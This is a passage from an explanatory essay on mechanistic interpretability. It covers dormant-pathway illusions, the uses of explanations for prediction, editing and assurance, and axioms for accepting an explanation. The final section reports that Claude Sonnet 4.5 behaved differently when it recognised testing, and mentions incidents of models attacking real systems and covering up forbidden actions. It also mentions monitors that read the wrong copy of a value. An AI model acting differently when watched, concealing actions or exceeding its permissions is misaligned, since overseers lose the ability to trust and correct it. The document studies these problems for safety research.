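With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping h₃ changes the output to 5, as expected. We get the same output if we rotate the coordinates so that one axis runs diagonally between h₁ and h₂, then swap the value on that axis instead. This adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂, so the hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, even though h₃ is unchanged. The swap uses the variation in the disconnected unit, h₁, to activate the dormant one, h₂, much as the parasite features did with a gender neuron.

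Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences that mention Mary and John and then end with "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, which later heads use to choose "Mary". The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues searched this MLP for a single direction that carries the position, and also searched the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results.

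| What they swapped | Reduction in the preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Best direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A reduction of 100% means that the model scores the two names equally on average. Most of the MLP direction's effect depends on a part of that direction that cannot influence the output by itself, so Makelov and colleagues call the direction an illusion. They found such directions even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

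Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about how networks represent information. They also consider the evidence weak, because they count a direction that changes 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had defended their other measure by pointing out that several components often share a signal, so three components with this much effect could together change the answer.

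The most technical objection is to the test of removing the disconnected part. When Wu and colleagues applied it to h₃ in the small network, the output after the swap fell from 5 to 1.8, so the test rejects the one unit that carries the signal. Their calculation leaves the remaining part of the direction shorter than length 1. If we rescale it, as the definition of a swap along a direction requires, h₃ keeps its full effect, but so does the diagonal direction. The test fails to distinguish h₃ from the diagonal direction with or without rescaling. This is less of a problem in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions, than in the small network, which has only one output and so only one direction in its hidden layer that matters.

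Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the small network, because a rotation makes the diagonal direction look like the real one. In GPT-2, the rotation would have to mix the MLP with other components that seem to do different jobs. They also acknowledge that a "true" explanation is hard to define and that the MLP might contain two signals that normally cancel out. They think such signals are unlikely, partly because their argument predicts a similar direction in every MLP between the two groups of heads.

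The reply is mostly about geometry and the quality of the evidence, so Méloux and colleagues read too much into it when they consider the debate resolved once each side states its goals. They reason that the disputed explanations still allow prediction and control, but the direction in the MLP gives little control over the answers. The remaining disagreement is about what the MLP does in a normal run. The best evidence on this comes from swapping the whole layer, which uses only activations that real sentences produce. The swap did not move the model towards the wrong name.

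### Predicting behaviour on familiar inputs

Of the four kinds of ambiguity, only a shortage of observed inputs harms prediction. Suppose a program predicts which customer messages a component will flag, and it is right on all 1,000 randomly chosen messages that were not used to write it. We can then be 95% confident that it is wrong on less than 0.3% of messages drawn the same way. A rival program that passes the same test can disagree with it on at most about 0.6% of them.

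These predictions don't depend on whether the component computes |x − y| or (x − y)² on bits, the order in which it combines its inputs, or which neurons it uses. The pragmatists are therefore right about this use, as long as rare errors are not especially harmful. An explanation with a low average error can still fail in the way described for seven 4s.

### Editing or replacing a component

A program that replaces a whole component must return the right outputs on every input it will receive. It does not have to use the same algorithm as the component, because the replacement removes that algorithm. If several components are replaced at once, small errors in the early replacements can give the later ones unfamiliar inputs. A replacement can therefore fail because it was fitted to too narrow a range of inputs, as well as because it was fitted to too little data.

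Editing part of a component also requires knowing which algorithm it uses. Suppose we want the component that computes the AND of a, b and c to ignore c. If it first computes a AND b and then combines the result with c, we can skip the last step and output the intermediate value. If it computes b AND c first, the same edit makes it ignore a instead, so it returns 0 for the input (1, 1, 0) when we wanted 1.

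An edit can also fail when an explanation gives the right algorithm but the wrong location. If the network stores a AND b in two places, the second may still determine the output after the first is edited.

A successful edit does not prove that the edited component stores the fact. ROME, a widely used method, changes the weights of a single MLP to replace a fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Earlier researchers had found that such edits work even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues propose that this happens because the edit can work through a dormant pathway. In layers 20 to 35 of the model they studied, changing activations along one direction closely imitated the edits, but had almost no effect without the direction's disconnected part.

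They do not count this against the edits, since editing is meant to change the model. But a successful edit does not show that the fact was stored where the edit was made. They also note that changing one fact often fails to change others that follow from it, so an edit needs to be tested on those too.

### Vouching for inputs nobody has tested

A domain that is too narrow does the most harm here. Suppose the small copying network has a second input, z, which feeds the dormant unit, so h₂ = z. If z is 0 in all the available data, the explanation "it returns x" passes every test of outputs. It also passes every interchange intervention on the three units, because the swapped values come from inputs where z is 0. But the network computes x + 2z, so for x = 1 and z = 3 it returns 7.

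Someone who reads the weights can see the connection from z. For this use, a dormant pathway is therefore worth searching for, even though it has not affected any behaviour observed so far.

Testing too few inputs also weakens the assurance, because random tests bound the average error but not the worst-case error. Rival algorithms matter if they behave differently outside the tested domain, as the two ways of copying a list do once a number repeats. Where a value is stored matters mainly when the assurance depends on a monitor that reads one copy while the network uses another.

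We can answer a safety question without a unique explanation, as long as every explanation that might be true leads to the same answer. For example, both programs for the AND of three bits return 0 whenever b is 0, so we can be sure the component does too without knowing which program it runs. On a small domain, checking the output for every input gives the same assurance.

For large models, nobody can list all the explanations that might be true. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team and co-wrote the paper on dormant pathways, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in July 2025 that he saw no realistic way to understand models well enough for "robust guarantees". He argued that interpretability can still be useful for safety without them.

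### Axioms for accepting an explanation

In *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) proposed requirements for accepting an explanation. They studied a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "x₀ or not x₁", and up to five variables. A formula can be true if some assignment of true or false to its variables satisfies every clause. The network was right on 99.76% of test formulas.

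In one explanation of the network, the first layer reads the clauses and the second tries the possible true/false assignments, of which there are at most 2⁵ = 32. Another well-known algorithm follows chains of implications from clause to clause and gives the same answers, so evidence that the network uses one algorithm rather than the other has to come from inside the network.

The axioms divide the network and the explanatory program into matching steps. They also require two translations, one from activations to the program's symbols and one from those symbols back to activations.

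| Axiom | What to run | What it has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | the program, from the start up to some step | the symbols read from the network at that step |
| Component equivalence | one step of the program, starting from the network's own state | the symbols read from the network after that step |
| Prefix replaceability | the program up to some step, then the rest of the network | the network's original output |
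| Component replaceability | the network, with one step done by the program | the network's original output |

Each match must hold with probability at least 1 − ε on inputs from a stated distribution. Researchers can estimate ε from a test set with little compute. The prefix axioms matter because errors can build up across steps. If each of five steps goes wrong independently on 2% of inputs, about 10% of runs contain an error. Palumbo and colleagues note that a well-known analysis of a modular addition network offered evidence similar to what the component axioms require, but none for the prefix axioms.

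These requirements suit prediction and replacement, and they make editing safer because they include checks on intermediate values. They do not cover untested inputs, so the explanation "it returns x" would satisfy all four axioms on data where z is always 0.

The axioms don't guarantee uniqueness either. If the translations can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any program that gives the right answers will pass, as happened with unrestricted maps in interchange interventions. Palumbo and colleagues describe the axioms as necessary but possibly not sufficient.

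Other proposals go further in some respects. The accuracy proofs for permutation networks cover every input instead of a sample. Méloux and colleagues recommend a framework from Vilas and colleagues (2024), modelled on cognitive neuroscience, which tests an explanation against many complementary criteria. Adding criteria should rule out more rival explanations, but nobody has shown that this would leave only one explanation.

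### What laboratories want from interpretability

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. The team now gives priority to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models at different levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss misbehaviour. Another is that the team needs to investigate incidents in which models attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

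These aims are pragmatic, but rival explanations can still interfere with them. Nanda and colleagues give an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model at first showed no misaligned behaviour, but it often recognised that it was being tested. When Lindsey's team subtracted a vector associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

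If the vector represents only awareness of being tested, the 8% is a better estimate of how the model behaves without that awareness. If the vector also represents caution, subtracting it may have caused some of the misbehaviour. One could check by subtracting it in situations that the model already treats as real, where a similar rise would point to caution.

Investigating an incident raises the same problem, because it requires finding out which process led to a particular action. Suppose a model attacks a real website during a security exercise. It may have mistaken the site for part of the exercise, or it may have recognised that the site was real and continued anyway. Both explanations predict the attack, but labelling the exercise more clearly would prevent it only in the first case.
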